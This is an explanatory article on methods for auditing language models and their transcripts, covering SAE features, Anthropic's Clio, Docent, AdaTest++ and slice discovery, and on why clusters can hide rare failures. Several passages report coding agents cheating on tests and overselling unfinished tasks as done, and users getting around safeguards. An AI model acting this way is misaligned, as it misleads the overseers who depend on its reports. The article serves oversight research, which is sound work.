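The filter uses only the labels, so a wrong label can cause it to drop a useful feature or keep an irrelevant one. In one test, the researchers instructed a model to structure its answers as lists of frequently asked questions, then looked for the features that had become more common. One of the top three was labelled "Qt framework and Q-prefixed technology terms", although the change had nothing to do with Qt, a programming toolkit. The feature probably responded to the letter Q in front of each question. An auditor who filtered for programming would keep this feature, and lists of questions would then look similar to answers about code.

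A label can also be accurate but describe a different property from the one the researchers want. When they searched for brief responses, the best-matching feature was for instructions to be brief. The SAE search scored 0.434, where 1 is a perfect ranking, while an ordinary embedding with example phrases from an LLM scored 0.657. Brevity may be hard for this method anyway, because it is a property of the whole response and the features describe single tokens.

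An auditor can reduce both problems by reading the labels that pass the filter and some of the texts that activate each feature. Jiang and colleagues wrote new labels for the 200 most important features before they compared models. Such checks don't help when a feature stays inactive on texts that fit its label, which can happen because of a fault called feature absorption.

### Properties the SAE never learned

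A filter can only select features that the SAE has. In a test of whether SAEs could reveal unusual combinations, the researchers hid a few Croatian texts full of emojis in a larger collection. An SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on the small model Gemma 2 2B, had no feature with "Croatian" or "Slavic" in its label and did not reveal the link between Croatian and emojis. SAEs with about 65,000 features revealed some of the hidden combinations, but their results were much noisier than those from the SAE for Llama.

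The Llama SAE has 4,015 features without labels, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that this may be because Goodfire removed many harmful features. An auditor looking for harmful answers could therefore be missing the most relevant features. The filter wouldn't reveal this, because it returns the 100 closest labels even if none of them is close. Before trusting the clusters, the auditor could write a few texts that clearly have the property and check that the remaining features are active on them.

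### A reader model that is not the model under audit

Because Llama reads the texts, whichever model wrote them, an auditor can study models whose internals are closed. Jiang and colleagues compared ten models' answers to 1,000 chat prompts and found that Grok-4 asked for more context most often, 46 percentage points ahead of the next model. The SAE embeddings can also be reused. Three comparisons of this kind took 3.5 million tokens, compared with 25.3 million when an LLM read the answers and summarised the differences.

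But the features show how Llama represents a text, not why another model produced it. An auditor could find a cluster of evasive answers even if the model under audit has no internal feature for evasion. Llama's features may also miss a distinction that the other model uses.

An auditor can use a pattern in the texts to predict the model's behaviour. Jiang and colleagues did this with Tulu-3, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They searched 10,000 of its training examples for features in the prompts that tended to occur with particular features in the responses. Features for maths and lists often occurred with a feature for "hope", because many answers to maths problems contained the words "I hope it is correct". An LLM that read the same examples in batches didn't find this connection.

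The researchers then wrote new prompts to see what triggered the phrase. Tulu-3 used it when a problem had several parts and involved a character, sometimes even when the problem was about coding. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another fine-tuned version of the same base model, never used it.

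## Clustering real conversations and agent transcripts

Jiang and colleagues chose a property by keeping some SAE features and ignoring the rest. An auditor can also write a question about the property, have a language model answer it for every text, and cluster the answers. Anthropic does this with conversations between its assistant, Claude, and the public. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which sorts far more conversations than people could read and hides the conversations themselves from most staff.

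### From conversations to a tree of clusters

Clio works in four steps:

1. Extract: Claude answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, in at most two sentences and without identifying details. Each such attribute is a facet. A simple program computes some facets, such as the number of turns.
2. Cluster: an embedding model turns each answer into 768 numbers, and k-means groups the answers.
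3. Describe: Claude reads 50 random answers from a cluster and the 50 nearest answers outside it, then writes a two-sentence summary and a name of up to ten words.
4. Arrange: Claude proposes broader categories, puts each cluster into one, and renames the categories to fit their contents. This repeats until the top level is small enough to browse.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 to process, of which $45 pays for the first step.

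The question determines the grouping, because the embedding model receives only the answers to it. In the four-answer example, asking for the topic gives nearly the same answer for A and B, which are both about medicines. Asking whether the assistant complied gives nearly the same answer for A and C, the two refusals.

### What people decide

According to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter post about the system, Claude powers these steps without human analysts. People still make the choices that determine what the steps produce:

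- which conversations to include, such as only those about US politics
- which question Claude answers
- how many clusters k-means forms
- how small a cluster can be before the system hides it
- which clusters to investigate

Anthropic keeps the number of clusters secret because a spammer could use it to work out how small a campaign must be to avoid forming its own cluster. The secrecy also means that outside auditors can't tell what a different number would have revealed. With ADAG, for example, whether a state got its own cluster could depend on the number of clusters.

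### How Clio reached 94% accuracy

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues created 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. They wrote 20 broad categories themselves. A version of Claude invented narrower topics within each category, wrote opening messages in 15 languages, and continued the conversations. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without being given the categories. The researchers then had Claude assign each cluster to one of the 20 categories. This put 94% of the conversations back in their original category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% for Georgian to 95.4% for English.

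Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful topics. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's tendency to avoid writing or discussing such material, and part to categories that overlap, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

The 94% shows that Clio's clusters seldom mix topics, but not that Clio would discover the right categories, because Claude received the list of original categories for the last step. The researchers ran another version without the list and compared Clio's own categories with the original ones by eye. Most were sensible, but many questions about geopolitics ended up under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". The original categories were also large, averaging about 970 conversations each, so the test shows little about how Clio handles a topic with only 20.

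### Checks by people

Staff also checked each step by hand. They used random conversations and conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged as potentially harmful.

| Check | Random | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Summary is accurate | 93% | 98% |
| Cluster title is accurate | 99% | 96% |
| Title of broader category is accurate | 95% | 99% |

The first row covers 200 conversations. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests and usually kept the more harmful ones. For the second row, staff reviewed 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

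These checks show that most of a cluster matches its title, but not how many similar conversations are in other clusters or what the title leaves out. A cluster of 100 conversations could pass even if three of them contained a serious fault.

### Detecting misuse

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it turns off the minimum cluster size and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. In one case, Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that someone was coordinating them, and removed them. Another cluster contained sexual role-play from many accounts that used the same complex prompt. Clio also led staff to accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

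In all three cases, the misuse was visible because it was frequent. Clustering helped most with the keyword requests, since a reviewer reading them one at a time would have found nothing wrong. Staff still had to read conversations before acting, and Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically based on a cluster.

### Checking safety classifiers

Anthropic also runs classifiers that flag harmful conversations. To look for the classifiers' mistakes, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate 500,000 conversations from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely concerning). They compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71.

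The clusters where they disagreed were the useful ones. The classifiers often flagged discussions of combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons and requests for help with CVs, probably because CVs contain personal details. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about uncensored novels with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in a cluster about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

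Some of the other 69% of conversations may have been harmless, so the 31% doesn't mean that the classifiers missed all the rest. Tamkin and colleagues treat Claude's ratings as correct for this comparison. The evidence for this is a correlation of 0.84 between Claude's ratings and people's on the 200 manually checked conversations. Claude and people therefore ranked the conversations similarly, but the correlation would be the same if Claude rated every conversation a point too high.

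### Outside researchers without the conversations

Anthropic ran all the checks described so far. In 2026, it let three outside groups run studies with the system, which it renamed Anthropic Insights that August. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* names the groups as Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic already had relationships with all three.

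Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the terms on which independent research groups studied the use of Claude. Each group wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them for roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied the Claude.ai chat service, and METR studied Claude Code, a programming tool. The system clustered the answers to open questions and counted the answers to multiple-choice and numerical ones. The groups received the names, descriptions and sizes of the clusters, but no conversations. The samples left out business customers.

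Before the real runs, the groups tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's own traffic, so some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading categories in the real runs. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had produced misleading clusters.

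Anthropic could review the work on four grounds: user privacy, information that would help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. The groups were free to publish findings that Anthropic didn't like. Anthropic staff read every cluster description before sharing it. They removed or redacted 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters in each study, which held 3.0% to 4.3% of the conversations. They shared most descriptions of misuse but redacted those that explained how users got around Anthropic's safeguards. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the released clusters and failed.

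Stanford found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

### What an outside auditor can't verify

Both findings depend on Claude's answers about conversations that the researchers couldn't read. METR partly addressed this by having Claude estimate the length of tasks from an earlier study, where the real times were known, and the estimates correlated with the real times. But the correlation would be the same if Claude overestimated every task by half, and the time saved would then look larger than it was. A comparison between two Claude models would be safer, as long as the error was the same for both.

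An outside auditor also has to trust Anthropic's account of how it drew the sample and what it redacted. The redacted clusters describe ways around the safeguards, which an auditor of those safeguards would particularly want to read. The auditor cannot rerun the clustering to see whether a group appears again. This matters because Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters.

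The same appendix gives reasons to distrust the labels. If a question asks for a criticism of every conversation, Claude will find one even where nothing went wrong. The naming instructions also slightly favour cluster names that clearly describe harm, so ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic recommends including a "nothing notable" option, and using multiple-choice questions to measure how common something is. It also says the 2024 accuracy figures cover questions about topic, and nobody should cite them for clusters about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions.

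Anthropic could let an auditor investigate such questions without exposing any users. The auditor would write conversations with known faults, and Anthropic would mix them into the sample and tell the auditor which clusters they ended up in.

### Docent: a program the auditor can inspect

An auditor who has the transcripts can check much more, but their length makes this difficult, especially for AI agents, which use tools and work through many steps. One agent transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, Transluce's introduction to its tool Docent. Transluce also helped develop ADAG.

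Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* describes an earlier version with tools for summarising, clustering and searching. The current version is built around analysis plans, which the lab announced in Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026). The user puts a question to a coding agent, and the agent writes a short program. Query steps select or count data, and reading steps have a language model read it. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* gives this example:

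1. A query selects 100 transcripts.
2. A language model reads each one and summarises any mistakes in one or two sentences.
3. A query collects the summaries.
4. A language model reads all the summaries together and sorts them into 5 to 10 categories.

The language model in step 4 both chooses the categories and sorts the data into them, so this plan uses no embeddings or k-means. The user can then have the model split the largest categories until each describes a mistake specific enough to fix.

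Transluce introduced the plans because coding agents make mistakes that don't show in their conclusions, such as misreading data or picking convenient examples. The user can inspect every query and prompt, and can require approval before reading steps run. The language model's claims include citations to the data it read. People can also label transcripts themselves and compare their labels with the model's.

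In a demonstration, Transluce wrote a plan to score 200 successful runs on SWE-rebench, a programming test, for signs of cheating. It found instances in about 15 minutes. In another case, GPT-5.1 Codex, an OpenAI programming model, scored 6.5 percentage points below its predecessor on the Terminal-Bench test. According to a summary of Transluce's work in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Docent traced the drop to timeouts. The newer model timed out on 49% of attempts and the older one on 29%.

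The time-out explanation is easier to check than most clusters, because anyone with the logs can count time-outs without relying on a language model's judgement. Running both models again with a longer limit would test whether time was the cause. Transluce advises using a language model's comparison of two systems only to propose hypotheses, since a model asked to find a difference will probably find one. A user could test whether one model explores files less, for example, by measuring exploration in each transcript separately and comparing the totals.

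### Listing what is notable in each part

LLM-driven feature discovery needs less direction from the user. Researchers tried it in a short exploratory project on Google's Gemini models, using 100,000 chat transcripts. They split each transcript into the user's messages, the model's thoughts (the reasoning it writes before answering) and its responses. A language model read each part separately and listed 10 to 20 notable aspects, such as "uses emojis" or "sycophantic response". The researchers embedded these phrases and clustered those from messages, thoughts and responses separately. A language model then read 100 random phrases from each cluster and gave the cluster a name of about five words.

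The most interesting clusters came from Gemini's thoughts. Some were about how many tokens it could still write, or whether a situation was real or role-play. In others, Gemini was stuck in a loop.

The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the 1,000 most common thought clusters and response clusters from the clusters of the user's messages. The classifiers mostly failed. The best F1 score for a response cluster was 0.89, for web error codes, which the classifier predicted from mentions of programming interfaces. The best for a thought cluster was 0.78, for estimating someone's age. A real behaviour may depend on details of the request that the phrases leave out, so the poor results don't prove that the other clusters are meaningless. But they give an auditor little reason to trust a cluster without reading its examples.

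The three methods differ in what they group and in how someone can check the result:

| | Clio | Docent's example plan | LLM-driven feature discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items grouped | One answer per conversation | One summary of mistakes per transcript | 10 to 20 phrases per part |
| Grouping done by | K-means | A language model | Clustering of embedded phrases |
| Way to check a group | A few authorised staff read conversations | The user opens the transcripts | The researchers read sample phrases |

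Clio puts each conversation in only one cluster for a given question, so it misses some of the content of conversations that cover several topics. Anthropic estimates that these make up about 10% of Claude.ai conversations. Feature discovery can put one transcript in many clusters, but its language model reads each part of the transcript separately. It therefore can't detect when a response contradicts the thoughts before it, which is one of the things an auditor would look for.

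### How rare failures disappear

Suppose 20 of 10,000 transcripts contain the same failure, and an auditor sorts all 10,000 into 100 clusters of 100. At best, all 20 are in one cluster and make up a fifth of it. If a language model names the cluster from 50 random members, as in Clio, about ten of those will contain the failure. But the model's instructions in Clio are to choose a name that reflects most of the members, so it will probably name the cluster after the other 80.

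The 20 failures are more likely to be scattered across topics. If the summaries describe only what the user asked for, a good answer and a disastrous one to the same request get the same summary. Each failure may then be the only one in its cluster, and half the time it isn't among the 50 examples the model reads.

Averages also hide failures. On Clio's scale of concern, a cluster with 20 conversations rated 5 and 80 rated 1 averages 1.8. Tamkin and colleagues left clusters below 1.75 off their chart to make it readable, so this cluster would only just be included. If only one of the 100 conversations were rated 5, the average would be 1.04 and the cluster would be left off.

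Making the clusters smaller helps only if the failures resemble each other in whatever the system extracts. With 500 clusters of 20, the failures could have their own cluster, but the auditor would have five times as many cluster names to read. In research runs, Anthropic also drops clusters below its minimum size or merges them with others, so even a cluster containing exactly the 20 failures could be lost. Sampling is riskier still, because a random sample of 100 of the 10,000 transcripts has an 82% chance of including none of the failures.

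Feature discovery could list a failure alongside the topic, but the language model is instructed to avoid aspects that apply to only a few examples. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove a behaviour is absent.

A better way to find a rare failure is to check every transcript for it. In Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, LLM judges examined 8,600 real transcripts for two kinds of misbehaviour. One was overselling, such as declaring an unfinished task done. The judges found severe overselling in 1.8% of the 4,788 transcripts they assessed for it from SWE-chat, a public collection. Clustering by programming task could easily have hidden these cases, which number about 86.

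Direct questions produce false alarms. If a judge catches all 20 failures in the example but wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,980 transcripts, it returns about 120 transcripts, of which about 100 are false alarms. A person can read that many. The auditor can also cluster only the flagged transcripts, and failures then make up a sixth of the collection instead of 0.2%. But the auditor has to suspect the failure before writing the question. A broader question, such as whether the agent made any mistake, requires less foresight but will probably flag many more transcripts.

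## Auditors sorting a model's failures

Rare failures are hard to find in ordinary conversations because the auditor can only read what users happened to ask. An auditor who can run the model can instead write inputs likely to make it fail, sort the failures into topics, and use the topics to decide what to test next.

### How AdaTest++ works

Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, built a tool for this called AdaTest++. The models they audited are now long out of date, but the tool shows clearly how a person and a language model can share the work:

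1. The auditor writes a few tests, or asks a language model for some in plain words, such as sentences about friendship.
2. The model under audit responds to each test, and the auditor marks the result "pass", "fail" or "not sure".
3. The auditor puts the tests into topic folders. A tree shows how many tests passed and failed in each folder.
4. The language model suggests more tests like the saved ones, or the auditor requests tests of a particular kind. The process then repeats from step 2.

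AdaTest, the earlier version of AdaTest++, could only suggest tests similar to those already saved. To improve on this, Rastogi and colleagues watched six researchers who study bias in algorithms. One saw a sentiment classifier label "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and suspected that it would misread any sentence with a happy first half and an unhappy second half. AdaTest++ has templates for requesting many sentences of a given form, so an auditor can quickly test such a suspicion.

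### What the participants contributed

Six practitioners from a large technology company each used the tool to audit a model for 30 minutes. Three looked for identity-based bias in Microsoft's Azure sentiment classifier, starting from 13 ready-made topics such as age and ability. The other three looked for false answers from a question-answering bot based on GPT-3, with no topics to start from. In that audit, GPT-3 also suggested the tests.

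| Average per person | Sentiment classifier | GPT-3 bot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 27.6 | 19.6 |
| Failures from tests the person wrote | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Passes | 24 | 21.3 |
| Not sure | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| New topics | 3.3 | 5.6 |

The participants found about 0.8 failures a minute. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they would have found fewer without the new features. Rastogi and colleagues mention rates of 0.6 to 2 a minute for the original AdaTest, but those come from earlier studies with easier tasks.

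The language model wrote most of the tests that exposed failures, but people often decided where to look. One participant noticed a children's maths textbook nearby and gave the bot simple sums. Another knew about gender bias in algorithms and asked for news about female priests, which the classifier wrongly labelled negative. A third concluded that the classifier labels any explanation of a stigmatised situation as negative, and tested this idea on several topics. A request for sentences about people's criminal history produced eight failures.

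People also decided what counted as a failure. One recorded failure is the bot's answer that the best band is probably Radiohead, which another auditor might consider a harmless opinion.

Sorting the failures was harder. Some participants could think of several ways to divide a folder, and others gave up. Those who audited the bot mostly sorted by what it did wrong, such as making things up, while those who audited the classifier sorted by subject. A single tree can't easily show both kinds of grouping. The same conflict arises when answers could be grouped either by topic or by whether the model refused.

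### A controlled comparison

A newer study, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), had 71 people audit a conversational shopping assistant both with and without help from AI agents. One agent suggested tests, another flagged possible failures, and a third drafted reports. The average success rate of the auditors' attacks rose from 4.0% without help to 14.2% with it, and each auditor explored a wider range of attacks.

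This is much stronger evidence that auditors find more failures with AI help, although it doesn't show which agent made the difference. But suggestions sometimes narrowed what auditors tried next, and auditors often accepted the agents' verdicts and reports with few changes. An audit like this needs someone to check a sample of the verdicts independently to see whether the extra failures are real.

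### Slice discovery

An auditor who has found some failures still needs a description of the inputs that cause them, such as "stop signs in snow", to predict where the model will fail next. Slice discovery algorithms automatically search a labelled dataset for slices, which are groups of similar items on which the model makes unusually many errors. SpRAy, which revealed the source tag in horse photographs, groups images by what the classifier relied on, whereas slice discovery also considers whether the model was right.

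Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether slices help people form correct hypotheses. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and ran two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, which both use a method related to k-means. Domino clusters image embeddings from a separate model, together with the true labels and the model's predictions. PlaneSpot clusters the audited model's own activations, together with its confidence. As a baseline, the researchers made groups of randomly chosen errors.

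Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups, without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, they looked at up to 20 images, described where the model seemed to fail, and marked the images that fitted the description. The researchers then searched the dataset for images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general.

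| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Images that fitted the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 of 20 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 of 20 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 of 20 |

Both algorithms did significantly better than random errors on the number of fitting images, but only Domino did so on the share of correct hypotheses. The percentages leave out 44 of the 180 hypotheses because the researchers couldn't find at least 15 matching images for each. Some of these may have been correct but about rare situations.

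The search for matching images also affects the result. It tended to return clear views of the object, so the model detected broccoli in 88% of the images returned by a search for "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli images. Johnson and colleagues therefore compared each hypothesis with images from a similar search. Domino still did better than PlaneSpot, and PlaneSpot better than the baseline, at every threshold they tried.

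### How a coherent slice can mislead

PlaneSpot's and Domino's slices looked equally coherent, with about 13 of the 20 images fitting the description. But across the slices from both algorithms, coherence did not predict whether a hypothesis was correct (the correlation was 0.06). When at least 15 images fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall.

A slice that contains only a model's failures can mislead an auditor about their cause. Suppose a model misses the giraffe in 20% of all giraffe photographs, and in 20 of the 100 that also show zebras. The zebras make no difference to the error rate, but an algorithm that searches for errors may collect exactly those 20 failures into a slice. Because every image in the slice shows a giraffe with zebras and the model is wrong on all of them, the auditor may conclude that the model fails on giraffes with zebras. To discover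 the mistake, the auditor has to look at the other 80 photographs that show both animals.

People also interpret the same slice differently. Three people described each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from the two algorithms. An auditor who asks one person to name a slice may therefore get only one of several possible hypotheses.

Later tools don't always include a test of this kind. For *HiBug2* (2025), four practitioners chose between two tools on criteria such as coherence and insight. *CB-SLICE* (2026) measures how purely each slice matches an already known group of errors. Neither measure shows whether someone reading a slice will form a correct hypothesis.

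### Teaching people where a language model fails

An earlier project clustered a language model's errors, described the clusters, and taught people to avoid the model on similar questions. This didn't improve people's accuracy when they answered exam questions with GPT-3.5's help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why. They use two measures to decide whether a group is worth teaching:

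coverage = errors in the group / all errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

Suppose a model makes 100 errors on a test, and a group of 60 questions contains 20 of them. The group's coverage is 20% (20 of the 100 errors), and its error ratio is 0.5 (20 errors to 40 correct answers). Because the error ratio includes correct answers, it would also show that the hypothesis about zebras is false.

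Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5 and first grouped questions by existing labels. On school maths problems labelled by skill, GPT-3.5 had five skills above this threshold, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. Both models therefore had failure patterns that people could be taught, but learning GPT-4o's one weak skill would not warn a person about nearly 89% of its errors.

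Automatic methods were inconsistent at finding the known patterns. On the five maths subjects where GPT-3.5 often failed, an LLM judge gave the earlier project's clustering method a score of 2.40. Simple prompting, which gave GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, scored 4.47. Another clustering method scored 4.53 on maths but only 1.67 on health, where simple prompting scored 3.50.

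The earlier project may also have measured the wrong thing. Someone can correctly decide not to trust the model on a question and still not know the answer, so their accuracy doesn't improve. When Stringham and colleagues measured whether people could anticipate the model's errors, they found teaching helped. Their results suggest that groups of errors can help people predict failures if the groups are accurate.

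### The representation matters, and may not transfer

The groups also depend on how the auditor represents the errors. *Representing and Clustering Errors in Offensive Language Detection* (Otey, Biester and Wilson, 2025) compared four representations of texts that two classifiers had mislabelled (196 in English and 106 in Levantine Arabic), clustering each with k-means. Annotators then saw four texts from one cluster and an intruder from another, and tried to pick the intruder. A question counted as correct if at least two of its three annotators got it right.

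| Representation | English | Levantine Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's last layer | 27.8% | 15.8% |
| Embedding of the text | 67.6% | 12.5% |
| Embedding of an LLM's notes on the text's language | 34.3% | 31.6% |
| Text and notes together | 67.6% | 17.6% |

In English, embedding the text worked well because it grouped errors by the people the text was about, such as a religious group. In Levantine Arabic, only the LLM's notes gave a result above 20%, the chance of one person guessing correctly. Otey and colleagues suggest this is because the notes were in Modern Standard Arabic, the variety the embedding model had learned.

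The Arabic ranking is uncertain because it is based on few questions. Each question used up four of the 106 errors, which allows at most 26 questions, so 31.6% must be 6 of 19 and the 17.6% for text and notes together must be 3 of 17. The two languages also had different classifiers, datasets and embedding models, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of language. The results still give auditors good reason to repeat the intruder test for each new language.

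A grouping can be useful even if people can't recognise it from the texts. The clusters from the English classifier's last layer almost perfectly separated hate speech the classifier had missed from harmless text it had flagged. An auditor would want to know about this difference, but the annotators had little chance of noticing it because they saw only the texts.

Some recent methods include information about the error in the representation they cluster. *ProbeLLM* (2026) has a language model describe how each wrong answer differs from the correct one, and embeds that description together with the question. *FailureScope* (2026) groups tasks mainly by which models fail them. Of its 25 clusters, 86.7% combined tasks from more than one benchmark, but the clusters overlap a good deal (silhouette score 0.119).

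### Turning a judge's comments into issues

A language model can also describe what is wrong with each answer before anyone groups the errors. In *CLEAR*, by Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2025), an LLM judge scores and comments on every answer. CLEAR then groups the comments on imperfect answers into recurring issues and links each comment to one or more of them. A dashboard shows how common each issue is and lets the user open the affected answers.

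Twelve practitioners and researchers tried the dashboard and rated it from 1 to 5. It scored 4.25 for saving time and 3.83 for trustworthiness. Some participants found the issues vague. The study had no control group and did not check whether the participants' conclusions about the models were correct. Given Johnson's results, high usefulness ratings are not enough to show that the groups lead people to the right conclusions.

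The percentages on the dashboard depend heavily on the judge's instructions. For one model's answers to technical support questions, a judge found no issues in 51.9% with general instructions, but in only 18.5% with criteria specific to the task. The percentages also depend on the grouping method. With the same specific criteria, the share of answers without issues was 18.5% when GPT-4o grouped the comments and 4.5% when an older clustering program did. An auditor can therefore compare two models only if the judge, the instructions and the grouping method stay the same.

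### Why failures per topic don't show how common they are

CLEAR at least works on a fixed set of questions. AdaTest++ has a feedback problem because the failures found so far influence the next tests.

Suppose a model fails equally often on arithmetic and on travel, and the auditor has saved one failure of each. The tool chooses the topic of each new test at random, in proportion to the number of failures saved on each topic. If the next failure is in arithmetic, arithmetic gets two-thirds of the tests until another failure is saved, so that failure will probably be in arithmetic too. By the time the auditor has 20 failures, every split from 1 and 19 to 19 and 1 is equally likely. In 10 of these 19 splits, one topic has at least three times as many failures as the other, although the model is equally bad at both. A third topic with no saved failures would never get a test.

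Real auditors are less mechanical, but the AdaTest++ study shows signs of the same problem. Participants who started with 13 topics did little open exploration and created fewer topics of their own than those who started with none, although the two groups also had different tasks. In the newer study by Park and colleagues, the AI's suggestions broadened exploration overall but could still narrow an auditor's next steps.

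Even without feedback, the number of failures in a folder depends on how many tests the auditor ran. It says nothing about how often users ask about that topic. These figures are invented:

| | Arithmetic | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in the audit | 40 | 10 |
| Failures in the audit | 20 | 1 |
| Share of real requests | 1% | 30% |
| Failure rate on real requests | 10% | 2% |
| Failures per 10,000 real requests | 10 | 60 |

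In the audit, arithmetic looks 20 times worse than travel, but users encounter six times as many failures about travel. Dividing failures by tests doesn't solve this, because auditors choose tests they expect the model to fail. One AdaTest++ participant kept adding "+ 5" to a sum until the bot got it wrong. Two participants also didn't save arithmetic tests that the bot passed, which raised the failure rate in their folders further. The 14.2% success rate in the shopping study likewise comes from deliberate attacks, not ordinary shopping.

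Automated searches have the same limitation. *FailureAtlas* (2025) looks for combinations of concepts that image generators fail to draw. SDXL Turbo failed on 42.3% of the combinations tried, compared with 56.3% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. But the search found more failing combinations for SDXL Turbo (439,942, compared with 247,430) because it tried more than twice as many with that model. The search starts with simple combinations and extends only those that don't fail, and SDXL Turbo failed less often early on, which left more combinations to extend.

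To estimate how common a failure is, an auditor needs a sample of real use that doesn't depend on where earlier failures turned up. *MonitrLLM* (2026), for example, reports failures in 45 of 194 conversations, or about 23%. This rate applies only to those conversations and their users. Many of the failures were recognisable only from the user's note about the outcome, so an auditor with the transcripts alone would have counted fewer.

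The auditor can still use the topics from a targeted search by counting how often each occurs in a random sample. To find topics the search missed, the auditor can set aside part of each round for tests unrelated to any saved failure, or bring in people who haven't seen the existing folders. The six AdaTest++ participants created 27 topics between them, and only two overlapped, so a seventh person would probably have found more.

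## Whether the groups hold up

The AdaTest++ participants' topics hardly overlapped, perhaps because each person found real failures in a different place. But a group can also be an accident if only one person finds it, or if it appears in only one collection of texts or one training run. An auditor can test a group by changing the person, the texts or the training run, one at a time.

### Another annotator

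Suppose two auditors read the same 100 clusters. Each calls 80 of them meaningful, and they give the same verdict on 80. That sounds like good agreement, but people who usually say "yes" will often agree by luck. By chance, both would say "yes" to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the clusters and "no" to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they would agree on 0.68. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining gap they close:

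κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The low value here reflects a real problem, because the auditors agreed on rejecting only ten clusters and each accepted half of what the other rejected. If each had accepted 50 clusters and they still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.6.

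Kappa is not very informative when there is almost nothing to reject. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) had pairs of annotators look for a pattern in sets of ten sentences. Each set held either the sentences that most activated one of BERT's neurons, the sentences that lay furthest along a random direction in the same space, or sentences picked at random. The annotators didn't know which kind they were reading.

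| Source of the sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 20 | 3 | 2 |
| Random directions | 33 | 27 | 0 | 6 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 | 14 | 11 |

On the random directions, the annotators agreed on 82% of the sets, but kappa can't be above 0 because they never rejected the same set. Perhaps every set had a pattern, or the annotators would have said "yes" to anything. The random sentences help distinguish these explanations because they give the annotators something to reject. Over all 87 sets, kappa is about 0.5, so the annotators could tell some sets from others.

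People also readily see patterns in random sentences. At least one annotator found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets. One of the six annotators recorded about 0.6 patterns per set and another recorded 1.6, so the number of "meaningful" clusters in an audit depends partly on who reads them.

### Another collection of texts

In "An Interpretability Illusion for BERT", Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the same neuron seemed to respond to different patterns in different collections of text. Among Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer were about the meaning of a song. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described characters taking objects such as a walkie-talkie out of a coat or briefcase. Across four collections, the annotated neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

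The researchers give two main reasons. Each collection fills its own region of BERT's embedding space, so the highest-scoring sentences come from a different region each time. Also, sentences close together in that space tend to be similar, so the top ten often have something in common whatever the direction. This would explain why random directions seemed as meaningful as neurons.

Some meanings did carry over between collections. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of the word–neuron pairs tested showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% showed one in all four collections.

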